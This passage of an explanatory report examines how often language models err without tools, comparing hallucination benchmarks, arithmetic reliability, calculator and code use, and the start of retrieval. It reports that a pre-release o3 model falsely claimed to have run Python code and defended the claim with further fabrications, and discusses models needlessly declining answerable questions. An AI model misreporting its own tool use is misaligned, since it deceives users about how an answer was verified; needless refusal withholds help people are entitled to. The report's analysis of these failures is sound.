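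A very high refusal rate may do little harm when a model's answers would mostly be guesses. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the R-Tuning-R version of LLaMA-7B answered fewer than 10% of the questions and got 4.4% of all the questions right, compared with 33.2% after ordinary tuning. But guessing among four options would get 25% right, and the base model got only 26.8%, so it had little relevant knowledge to begin with. The needless refusals in Liang and colleagues' experiment are a clearer problem. Even with the penalty, their model declined a fifth of the answerable questions, and its accuracy on all answerable questions was ten points lower than that of the version that almost never refused.

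In the ParaRel experiment, R-Tuning-R lost about one correct answer for each error it avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a missing one, which is probably true of a drug dose but not of a pub quiz, where a wrong guess loses no points.

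## How often are current models wrong without tools?

In late 2026, the leading models on the main test of closed-book knowledge answered from under 5% to about 22% of its questions incorrectly. The differences between models are due more to how readily each one declines to answer than to how much it knows. The questions are deliberately hard, so errors on everyday requests are probably much rarer, though there is less evidence for this.

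### What AA-Omniscience asks

The test is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original set of 6,000 questions (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025) covers 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. One sample question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case.

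An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and then revised the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The system discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because it tested knowledge of a particular page rather than the subject. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult, aiming for questions that only an expert in the field could answer.

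The models get no documents or tools. The prompt asks for just the answer and adds that it is better to admit not knowing than to get the answer wrong. A separate model then gives each answer one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, the grades work like this:

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
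| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | Not certain without checking a reliable source |

The grading can be strict. When the reference answer is software version 1.5.0, the grader is instructed to mark "1.5" as incorrect, though many programmers would accept it. Some of the reported errors are therefore imprecise answers that a user might not mind.

### Three measures, and two models on 100 questions

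Artificial Analysis reports three numbers for each model:

accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partially right + declined)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and neither gives a partially correct answer:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong | 10 | 30 |
| Declined | 30 | 4 |
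| Accuracy | 60% | 66% |
| Hallucination rate | 10/40 = 25% | 30/34 = 88% |
| Net score | 50 | 36 |

Model B has the higher accuracy, but it may not have learned any more facts than Model A. If both have learned the same 60 answers, B guessed at 26 questions that A declined and got six right.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right, not among all its answers. Model B failed to get 34 questions right and gave wrong answers to 30 of them, so its rate is 88%. It gave 96 answers in total, so 31% of its answers were wrong.

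The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Model B learned the answers to the four questions it declined, it would have 70 right and 30 wrong, and its hallucination rate would rise to 100% even though it made no new errors. The rate also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Model B's points from this test would therefore fall from 7.2 to 7.0.

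With the same weighting, Model A, which is more cautious, would gain from answering one more question only if it were at least 65% sure of the answer, compared with 50% under the net score. This is roughly what critics of accuracy scores have asked for.

A model that declined every question would score zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

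### From November 2025 to November 2026

Artificial Analysis reported in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that launched the test, that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8. It got 36% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 31% wrong. GPT-5 got more questions right, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% means it got about half of all the questions wrong.

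The next table lists the leaders at launch and on three later dates. The April figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page, the September figures from a later edition of that page, and the November 2026 figures from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

| Date | Version | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Grok 4 and GPT-5, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
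| 24 April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| 16 September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| 1 November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

The last row is not comparable with the others because Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had already published, corrected some others and added new ones, leaving a smaller test of 3,000 questions. Most models score lower on the new version, but Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose from 43 to 46 because the test changed, not because the model improved.

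Within version 1, the highest accuracy rose by 28 points in ten months. Memorising the published questions could have added at most 10 points, because they made up only a tenth of the set. More recent training data can't explain much of the gain either, since fewer than 2% of the questions concern facts that first became available in 2025. But some of it may come from how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They favoured questions that were hard for the models of 2025, which would have lowered those models' scores more than later models' scores.

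The share of wrong answers fell much less than the share of right answers rose. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right, with a net score of 43, and about 24% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got about 31% wrong the year before. Both models answer most questions, whereas the models that now make very few errors do so largely by declining to answer.

### How three models can each be the best

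In the November results, a different model leads on each measure. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, which for Claude Fable 5.1 is 68 − 46, or 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon was not among the top three for accuracy, but its accuracy follows from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%:

accuracy = (0.54 + 0.11) ÷ (1 + 0.11) ≈ 59%

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right |
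|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

Claude Fable 5.1 attempts nearly all the questions and has the highest accuracy. Its hallucination rate, calculated the same way as Model B's, is roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a higher net score than Claude Fable 5.1 because its accuracy is about nine points lower but its share of wrong answers is about 17 points lower.

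Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer even more often. Its net score was outside the top three, so it was no higher than 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, that implies it answered at most 48% of the questions correctly and between 2% and 4% incorrectly.

Which model has the higher net score depends on the size of the penalty for errors. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract half a point for an error instead of a whole one. With that penalty, the same answers would give Claude Fable 5.1 a score of about 57 and Gemini 4 Carbon about 56. If each error cost three points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 about 2. Claude Fable 5.1 is more useful for someone who checks every answer anyway, but Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly safer for someone who can't check.

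A low hallucination rate doesn't by itself show that a model answers many questions correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, which had the lowest rate in September, has only about a billion parameters and can't hold many facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the lowest rate in the launch results, is a milder case. It got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

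Larger models generally recall more facts. Jackson and colleagues found that, among models with published weights, accuracy rose with the number of parameters, but hallucination rates did not consistently fall. Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model from 2024, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because it guessed less.

The best model also depended on the subject. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and the sciences. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in the sciences. Those models are out of date, but an overall ranking can probably still hide large differences in the field someone is choosing a model for.

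### SimpleQA Verified

A second test, with different questions, shows how much the results depend on the test. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google cut OpenAI's SimpleQA down to 1,000 questions. The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, and some of its reference answers were wrong or disputed. The researchers removed duplicates, balanced the topics and checked the answers against several sources.

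The new grader is also more lenient with numbers. For example, the reference answer for how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. The old grader marked 2,111,532 as incorrect, but the new one accepts anything within about 5%.

These are some results for models from 2025 without tools. The share of wrong answers is the share of questions attempted minus the share answered correctly.

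| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% |

Haas and colleagues rank models by F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy when answering, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × right ÷ (all questions + questions attempted)

With this formula, an extra guess raises a model's score if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 55.6%, so any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right would raise its score. The formula penalizes wrong guesses far less than the net score in AA-Omniscience does, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4 came only seventh of 13, with an F1 of 28.3%.

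A model's rank on one set of questions is evidently a weak guide to its rank on another, even when the measure is the same. Scored by right answers minus wrong ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro would lead this table with about 12 points, and Claude Opus 4 would have about 3. Yet Claude 4.1 Opus, a close successor to Claude Opus 4, came first on that measure in AA-Omniscience two months later.

Google made both the test and the winning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result calls for some caution, although the model also came first on OpenAI's original questions.

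Anthropic has since reported a higher score. Claude Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly in 2026, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests and safety). The same notes put its score on AA-Omniscience at 70.8%, above the 67% that led Artificial Analysis' own ranking in September. Both figures are Anthropic's own, and neither shows how many of the remaining 30% of questions the model got wrong and how many it declined to answer, which is what matters most to a user.

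### Hard questions and ordinary requests

The people who build these tests remove easy questions, so none of these percentages is the chance that a chatbot's next answer is wrong. For example, SimpleQA Verified had 1,073 questions after cleaning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4% on them. In the last step, the researchers dropped 73 questions, discarding ones that all the leading models had answered correctly. Gemini's score fell to 55.6%, even though its answers to the remaining questions hadn't changed.

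A test that starts from questions people really ask still doesn't measure how often models are wrong in ordinary use if it keeps only the hard ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test based on questions that interest many users, with answers that appear in Wikipedia, but that test keeps only the questions that models still found challenging.

This filtering makes sense for comparing models, because a test can't distinguish between models that all get 99% of the questions right. OpenAI gives a similar warning about some of its safety tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It says it built them around cases its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average use.

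To estimate errors in ordinary use, someone has to sample ordinary requests. OpenAI has done something close to this with prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and a grading model with web access. Aigazine reports these results from the company's system card for GPT-5.2:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
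| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The two columns differ because a response usually contains several claims. If a response makes seven claims and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.992⁷ ≈ 5.5%

So a model can be right about more than 99% of its claims and still make an error in about one in 18 responses. Real errors probably cluster in difficult answers, and the second column counts only major ones, so this only illustrates how the two rates can both be true.

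These figures are far below the error rates on AA-Omniscience. The true rates are surely lower too, but how much lower is uncertain. The figures come from OpenAI itself, describe models it has since replaced, and may include answers written with web search switched on, in which case the closed-book rate would be higher. They also shouldn't be combined with OpenAI's earlier figures. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, against 12.9% for GPT-4o (CCStartup, *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less*, 2025). The 9.6% figure is almost nine times the 1.1% in the table for GPT-5 Thinking. A change in model setting, prompts or grading could explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

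Ordinary use is also harder than a test in some ways. Users rarely remind a model that it may decline to answer, as the AA-Omniscience prompt does, and they often want a page of explanation, which gives the model many more chances to make a mistake than an answer that is a single date or name.

A person's own error rate depends heavily on what they ask. Suppose a model is wrong on 22% of expert-level questions and on 0.5% of everything else (the second figure is invented for the example). Someone who asks an expert-level question one time in 50 will get a wrong answer about 0.9% of the time:

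0.02 × 22% + 0.98 × 0.5% ≈ 0.9%

For a lawyer who spends half the day asking about obscure rulings, the same model is wrong about 11% of the time.

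## How do calculators and code give correct computations?

Multiplication, unlike an obscure court ruling, can be worked out from general principles. Leading language models can explain how to multiply, but in January 2026 GPT-5.2 got 127 × 82 wrong when it had to give the answer at once. A calculator gets it right every time, so connecting a model to one removes this source of error. The model can still make mistakes in deciding whether to use the calculator, what to enter and how to report the result.

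### Multiplying without a calculator

Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, measured how far a model gets before its first mistake. The method fixes a model, a type of problem and the exact wording of the prompt, and gives every problem a size. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers, so 127 × 82 has size 127. If C is the set of problems the model answers correctly and T_n is the set of all problems of size n or less, then

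zero-error horizon = the largest n for which T_n ⊆ C

The model gets every problem up to that size right, and at least one problem of the next size wrong.

The test is exhaustive, which means that it covers every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until an error turns up. GPT-5.2's horizon for multiplication was 126, so it got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 smaller products right. A test that sampled a few hundred products could easily have missed the error at 127 × 82. These were the first failures on four tasks:

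| Task | Horizon | First failure | Correct answer | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 126 | 127 × 82 | 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s even (0) or odd (1)? | 4 | 11000 | 0 | 1 |
| Do the brackets balance? | 10 | A nested string of 11 brackets | No | Yes |
| How many colours does a graph need, if linked points must differ? | 4 | Five points with four links | 2 | 3 |

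The bracket error is the oddest, because an odd number of brackets can never balance.

In the multiplication prompt, Sato told GPT-5.2 to answer with only the integer. Someone multiplying 127 by 82 on paper would write down 127 × 80 = 10,160 and 127 × 2 = 254, then add them. GPT-5.2 could not write out these steps and had to begin with the leading digits, which depend on carries it had not written down. Its answer, 10,314, is what you get if you add 10,160 and 254 but forget the carry from the tens column.

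That may be a coincidence, but Sato found a similar pattern in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The smallest gave 2 as the answer to 1 × 1. In the largest, which has 72 billion parameters, 90% of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten no greater than 100, compared with 58% in the smallest. This suggests that larger models do something like long multiplication and make mistakes in the steps, while small ones rely more on memorised products.

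A single error is enough to set a model's horizon, so a model with a short horizon can still be right most of the time. The largest Qwen2.5 model got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, but its horizon was only 42. For the same reason, the horizon varies with the prompt. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the same request. GPT-5.2 could therefore still get a two-digit product wrong in the middle of a longer conversation.

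Models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports that the reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 100% without tools on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. But the competition has only 30 problems a year, too few to reveal rare errors, and reasoning does not prevent every error. On 22 January 2026, Sato found that GPT-5.2 Thinking still often called the unbalanced brackets balanced. Newer models may well do better, but there seem to be no published horizons for them yet.

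Long calculations are harder still because every step is another chance to slip. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, give the example of 50 additions, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

With 99.9% reliability per addition, the chance is about 95%, which is still a poor record for an accounts department.

### A tool call, step by step

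This is what happens when a user asks the same question of a model that has a calculator:

| Step | What happens | Exact or predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Software adds a note to the prompt about a tool named "calculator", which takes an arithmetic expression and returns its value | Exact |
| Decision | The model begins a tool call instead of an answer | Predicted |
| Request | The model writes the tool's name and "127 * 82" in the required format | Predicted |
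| Execution | The software pauses the model, reads the request and runs the calculator | Exact |
| Result | The software adds "10414" to the text the model is working from | Exact |
| Answer | The model continues from the longer text and writes "127 × 82 = 10,414" | Predicted |

The model generates its steps, including the calculator request, as ordinary text, and other software runs the calculator. These steps are usually reliable because copying "127" from the question is far easier than multiplying it. But if the model swaps two digits and requests 127 * 28, the calculator will return 3,556, which is correct for that request but doesn't answer the user's question. Developers can ensure that the request has a valid format, but not that it contains the right numbers.

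These steps are exact in the sense that the program does the same thing every time, but some digits of the result can still be wrong. An early research calculator for language models rounded every result to two decimal places, so it gave 0.29 for 400/1400. Python, the language models most often use for calculations, handles whole numbers of any length exactly. It stores most decimals approximately, so it gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, though an error this small rarely matters.

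A correct result may also need interpretation. In one problem from *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. The answer options are clock times, so the model has to convert 0.05 hours into three minutes and choose 1:03 p.m. If it reads 2.05 as two hours and five minutes, its answer will be wrong even though the calculation was correct.

A calculator does not guarantee an unlimited horizon. Sato accepts that a model with a calculator might reach one, but notes that the model may do small sums without the tool, or skip a call to save space in a long task. It may also make a mistake when using the result in its answer. The same loop can run a search engine, but search results, unlike a calculator's, may themselves be false.

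### How models learn to call tools

A base model has seen very few tool calls in its training text, so it has to learn both the format and when a call is useful. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught both with only a handful of human-written examples per tool. They had GPT-J, an open base model with 6.7 billion parameters, insert possible calls into ordinary web pages. They then ran all the calls and kept only those whose results helped the model predict the text that followed.

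The rule for keeping a call is

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

L⁺ is the next-token penalty on the following text when the model has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two penalties, one with no call and one with the call but no result. Using the lower penalty ensures that only the result gets credit, since the wording of a question can give away part of the answer. The threshold τ sets how much lower L⁺ must be than L⁻. Only the next five tokens count, with weights in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, so a useful call has to come just before the information it provides.

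According to one page in the training data, Venus, at 735 kelvin, is 1.47 times hotter than it would be with an atmosphere like Earth's (499 kelvin). The model inserted a call to divide 735 by 499 just before "1.47". The result lowered the penalty by 1.59, which roughly means the next few tokens became five times as likely. With a threshold of 1, that call stays. According to another page, 85 patients (23%) reached a hospital ward alive, and 65% of these had a heart condition. The model inserted a call to divide 85 by 23, which is meaningless. The result, 3.70, raised the penalty slightly, so the rule removes the call.

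The rule can keep calls that return irrelevant text. A search for "Fast train success", prompted by a page urging readers to catch a fast train to success, returned a passage about a 1971 pop single. It still lowered the penalty by 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. The rule also favors results that agree with the page, even when the page is wrong. If a page says that 400 out of 1,400 people is 40%, the correct result makes "40%" less likely, so the rule discards the call.

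Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the same web pages with the surviving calls left in. They gave the model a calculator that could only add, subtract, multiply and divide. On ASDiv, a set of school math word problems, accuracy rose from 7.5% to 40.4%. With the calculator switched off, the trained model got 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator, though training on the calls seems to have helped a little by itself. GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, got 14.0% without tools.

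However, the method was inefficient, yielding only a few thousand useful calculator calls from more than a million documents. The model also couldn't feed one tool's output into another, because its training data contained no examples of chained calls.

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools. OpenAI used it to train o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, to run Python and other tools while reasoning. The blogger thezvi's first impression, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, was that o3 was modestly more intelligent, but that its better access to tools and its sense of when to use them mattered more.

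The training procedure that became common in 2025 and 2026 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with the model allowed to call tools while it attempts a problem. A script still checks the final answers, and training favours attempts that score above their group's average. The update usually excludes tokens that came from the tool, because the model did not write them.

If a model attempts 127 × 82 eight times during training, it might use a calculator in four attempts and get all of them right, but get only one of the other four right. With one point for each correct answer, the average score is 5/8, or 0.625. Each calculator attempt scores 0.375 above this average, while the unaided attempts average 0.25, which is 0.375 below it. Training therefore makes the model more likely to call the calculator for products like this one, without anyone writing a rule about when to call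 it.

With 2 × 3, all eight attempts would be right, so none would score above the average. Training would then not discourage a pointless tool call unless the developer deducted points for each call.

Sato cites a 2025 finding by Dong and colleagues that a model's uncertainty rises sharply just after a tool returns its result, perhaps because tool output looks unlike most of the text the model trained on. Their training method, Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization, tries extra continuations from those uncertain points so the model gets more practice at using results.

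### Letting the model write a program

A calculator handles one expression at a time, but many problems need a chain of them. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a whole program, which a Python interpreter then ran. They tested the method mainly with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The prompt contained a few word problems with solutions written as short programs, followed by a new problem. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies the price by the number of bagels, and subtracts the result from her money. The examples left out the final answers because the interpreter would compute them.

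Gao and colleagues compared this with two other ways of using Codex. In one, it gave the answer immediately, and in the other, it wrote out its reasoning and did the arithmetic itself. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems in which half of the numbers are whole numbers from 0 to 8. To make GSM-Hard, they replaced one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
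|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written reasoning | 65.6% | 23.1% |
| Program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

To find out why written reasoning did so badly with large numbers, Gao and colleagues compared the model's solutions to the original and large-number versions of 25 problems. In 16 of them, the reasoning was almost the same and only the arithmetic had gone wrong. The program method's accuracy still fell by about 11 points, although Python multiplies large numbers as easily as small ones. Some of that loss must come from worse programs, and some may come from problems that stop making sense with large numbers, such as one where a child owns four million marbles.

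*Program of Thoughts Prompting*, which introduced nearly the same method, tested whether using a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's written solutions would work as well as having Codex write programs. The calculator raised accuracy on GSM8K from 63.1% to only 65.4%, while programs reached 71.6%. The correction was a rigid step applied after the solution was written, and it missed many of the calculations. A program can also repeat a step 50 times in two lines, or pass an equation to a software library that solves it.

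Better models gain less from code on easy problems. GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K with written reasoning and 97.2% with programs, and on another set of simple problems the difference was only 0.4 points. On FinQA, which asks about figures in company reports, programs raised its score from 58.2% to 74.0%. These results are from 2023 or earlier, and models that reason at length have since become much better at arithmetic. Programs are still more accurate when the numbers are long or there are many steps.

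### A program that runs perfectly and gives the wrong answer

Running a program accurately doesn't help if the program describes the wrong problem. In a problem from Gao and colleagues, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves are left. A program that subtracts the returned loaves instead of adding them will give 62 instead of 74, even though its arithmetic is correct.

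A model might write this program:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold - returned
```

Python runs the program without an error and returns 62. But the returned loaves came back to the bakery, so the last line should add them, which gives 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. In the paper's example, a model that wrote its reasoning in words made the same mistake and also answered 62. A calculator would not have caught the mistake, because the arithmetic in every step was correct.

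*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an interpreter runs a wrong program exactly as written, so it doesn't catch mistakes in translating the problem into code. Python does report some mistakes, such as a misspelled name or a division by zero, and a model can read the error message and try again. But Python can't detect that a program uses the wrong operation for the problem, such as adding loaves that should be subtracted.

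Codex failed 28% of GSM8K problems when it wrote programs to solve them. Python doesn't miscalculate 93 + 39, so nearly all of those failures must come from mistakes in the programs. Better models write better programs (GPT-4 scored 97.2%), but their remaining errors are of the same kind.

Programs at least make such errors easier to find. Gao and colleagues found that meaningful variable names were critical to the model's performance, and they also help a human reader. A line that subtracts "returned" looks more suspicious than "200 − 132 − 6". A simple test would also expose the bakery error. If the bakery sells nothing and gets 6 loaves back, it should have more than 200, but the program gives 194. The survey recommends pairing programs with validation for this reason. However, a test that the same model writes may repeat its misunderstanding, so an independent check is more useful.

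### Missing, needless and invented calls

A model can fail to use a tool that could help it. When Toolformer always chose its most likely next token, it called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in WebQS, a set of factual questions for which it could search Wikipedia. Starting a call whenever the token that opens one was among the ten most likely raised this to 100%, and accuracy rose from 19.3% to 26.3%.

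Toolformer originally tended to skip tool calls when it was more likely to answer correctly without one. On T-REx, a test of simple facts, it got 44.3% right on the questions where it chose not to call a tool, compared with 34.9% across the whole test without tools. But it skipped calls far too often, and its decisions depended on the exact wording of the question.

The opposite problem is calling tools needlessly. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) cites research from the same year in which unrestricted access to tools led models to overuse them, which confused the models and made their answers worse. A needless call to a calculator mostly wastes time. The risk is greater when a tool can produce something that looks like an answer but isn't enough to settle the question.

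Models can also claim to have used a tool when they haven't. In April 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that o3 often claimed to have run Python code in tests where it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, it defended them with more false claims. In one case it claimed to have run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

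A model generates the claim that it ran a program the same way it generates any other text, so it can make the claim without running one. When the claim is false, it is a factual error even if the number beside it is correct, and it is particularly harmful because it gives the user a reason not to check. A reader might reasonably doubt a many-digit product that a model wrote out directly, but "I ran this in Python" suggests that a program computed the answer.

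Transluce suggested several possible causes. Training that rewards only the final answer does not penalize a false account of how the model reached it. The developers' software also removes o3's earlier reasoning from the conversation, so when a user asks how it reached an answer, the model may have no record of that reasoning and can only make up a plausible history. In OpenAI's own tests, o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor o1, so it made more correct claims and more false ones.

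Invented tool use is one of the easier fabrications for whoever runs the software to catch, because a real call leaves a record of the request and the result. Users who see only the final answer can't check that record, which is a good reason for chatbots to display the code they run and its output.

### When code replaces the argument

*From Proof to Program* describes a less obvious failure, which it calls "tool-induced myopia". It found that models often use a program's output in place of an argument. This can happen even when the model actually runs the code, the code works, and the final answer is right.

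A language model can use a tool correctly and still reach a false conclusion. For example, a program that computes n² + n + 41 for every whole number n from 0 to 39 finds a prime each time. If the model's output then includes "systematic checks show that the result is always prime", that conclusion is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. In competition problems, a guess based on such checks is more often right, and checking the final answer then doesn't reveal that the proof is missing.

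The researchers collected 1,679 competition problems for which another model judged Python useful but insufficient. They used 1,000 to test seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each with and without Python, and kept the rest for training. Besides the final answer, they measured three aspects of the reasoning, restricting these measures to correctly answered problems:

- The miss rate is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution leaves out.
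- The win rate is how often GPT-5, acting as judge, found fewer errors in one version's solution than in the other's.
- The step score comes from a separate model trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

| Model | Correct answers, without and with Python | Miss rate, without and with | Win rate, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0%, 28.7% | 45.7%, 49.9% | 58.6%, 41.4% |
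| GPT-5 | 67.5%, 71.9% | 38.8%, 43.8% | 56.0%, 44.0% |
| o4-mini | 45.1%, 64.4% | 45.5%, 47.6% | 49.0%, 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0%, 40.5% | 50.9%, 52.8% | 41.3%, 58.6% |
| Average of all seven | 37.8%, 43.3% | 46.2%, 48.8% | 52.4%, 47.6% |

On average, Python made the answers better but the reasoning somewhat worse, and the average step score fell from 76.7 to 71.1. Mistakes in arithmetic and algebra became rarer, while faulty logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common in nearly all the models.

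According to the abstract, the reasoning "consistently deteriorates" and models without tools win up to 41.5% more often. The 41.5% is the relative difference between win rates of 58.6% and 41.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, a gap of about 17 percentage points. "Consistently" is too strong, because the judge preferred the Python version narrowly for o4-mini and by a wide margin for Claude Opus 4, the two models whose accuracy improved most. The miss rate rose for all seven models, but it can penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. The step score also has problems, since it was far higher for GPT-4.1 than for the stronger GPT-5.

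Fatahi Bayat and colleagues then grouped the solutions by the number of tool calls: 0 to 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 11, and 12 or more. In most models, as the number of calls grew, the version without Python won more often, the miss rate generally rose, and the step score typically fell. These trends sometimes reversed in the group with 12 or more calls, which contained few solutions. The complexity of the code made no difference.

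This pattern fits the idea that heavier tool use harms reasoning, but it doesn't establish it. Models probably make more calls on harder problems, and harder problems also produce worse solutions. The win rate is the best evidence against difficulty as the explanation, because it compares two solutions to the same problem by the same model. But the problems that lead a model to make a dozen calls may also be the ones where models are most likely to try brute-force search. Separating the effect of the calls from the effect of the problem would require limiting the number of calls at random and checking whether the reasoning improves.

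The researchers also read 70 solutions, ten from each model, and found the problem in 54.3% of them. They had picked the solutions that looked worst on their automatic measures, so this percentage doesn't estimate how common the problem is overall. The weaker models' solutions often contained telltale phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 substituted code output for the derivation without comment.

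Two remedies partly worked on GPT-4.1. The simpler one added a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. The judge preferred the new solutions to the model's ordinary Python solutions only 52.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the model's 24.6% without Python.

The other remedy was direct preference optimization. For each training problem, the researchers took a solution written under the new instruction and had the model rewrite part of it to rely too heavily on code. Training on these pairs taught the model to prefer the fuller argument. Both versions had the same results, so correctness could not explain the preference.

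After this training, the judge preferred the new solutions to the ordinary Python ones 58.2% of the time. The miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%. Accuracy rose by 0.6 points to 27.6%, but that is only six more problems in a thousand and could easily be chance. The step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3, so the training seems to have produced fuller arguments without making each step more reliable.

How much this matters depends on what the user needs. A well-designed computer search is often enough for an engineer who wants the numerical minimum of a function, but not for a student who has to prove that no smaller value exists, or for anyone who plans to apply the result to cases the program never tried.

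## How does retrieval supply correct facts?

A model can't calculate who played the harmonica on the theme tune of *The Rockford Files*, a 1970s American detective series. It must either have the name in its weights or look it up. Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and places them in the text the model reads before answering. The model then has to read the answer instead of recalling it, which is usually easier, but this helps only if the search finds the right page and the page is correct.

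### One lookup, step by step

The harmonica question comes from the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, and the answer is Tommy Morgan. A system in the style of Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, would look it up like this:

1. Software splits a collection of documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 words, which gave 21 million passages.
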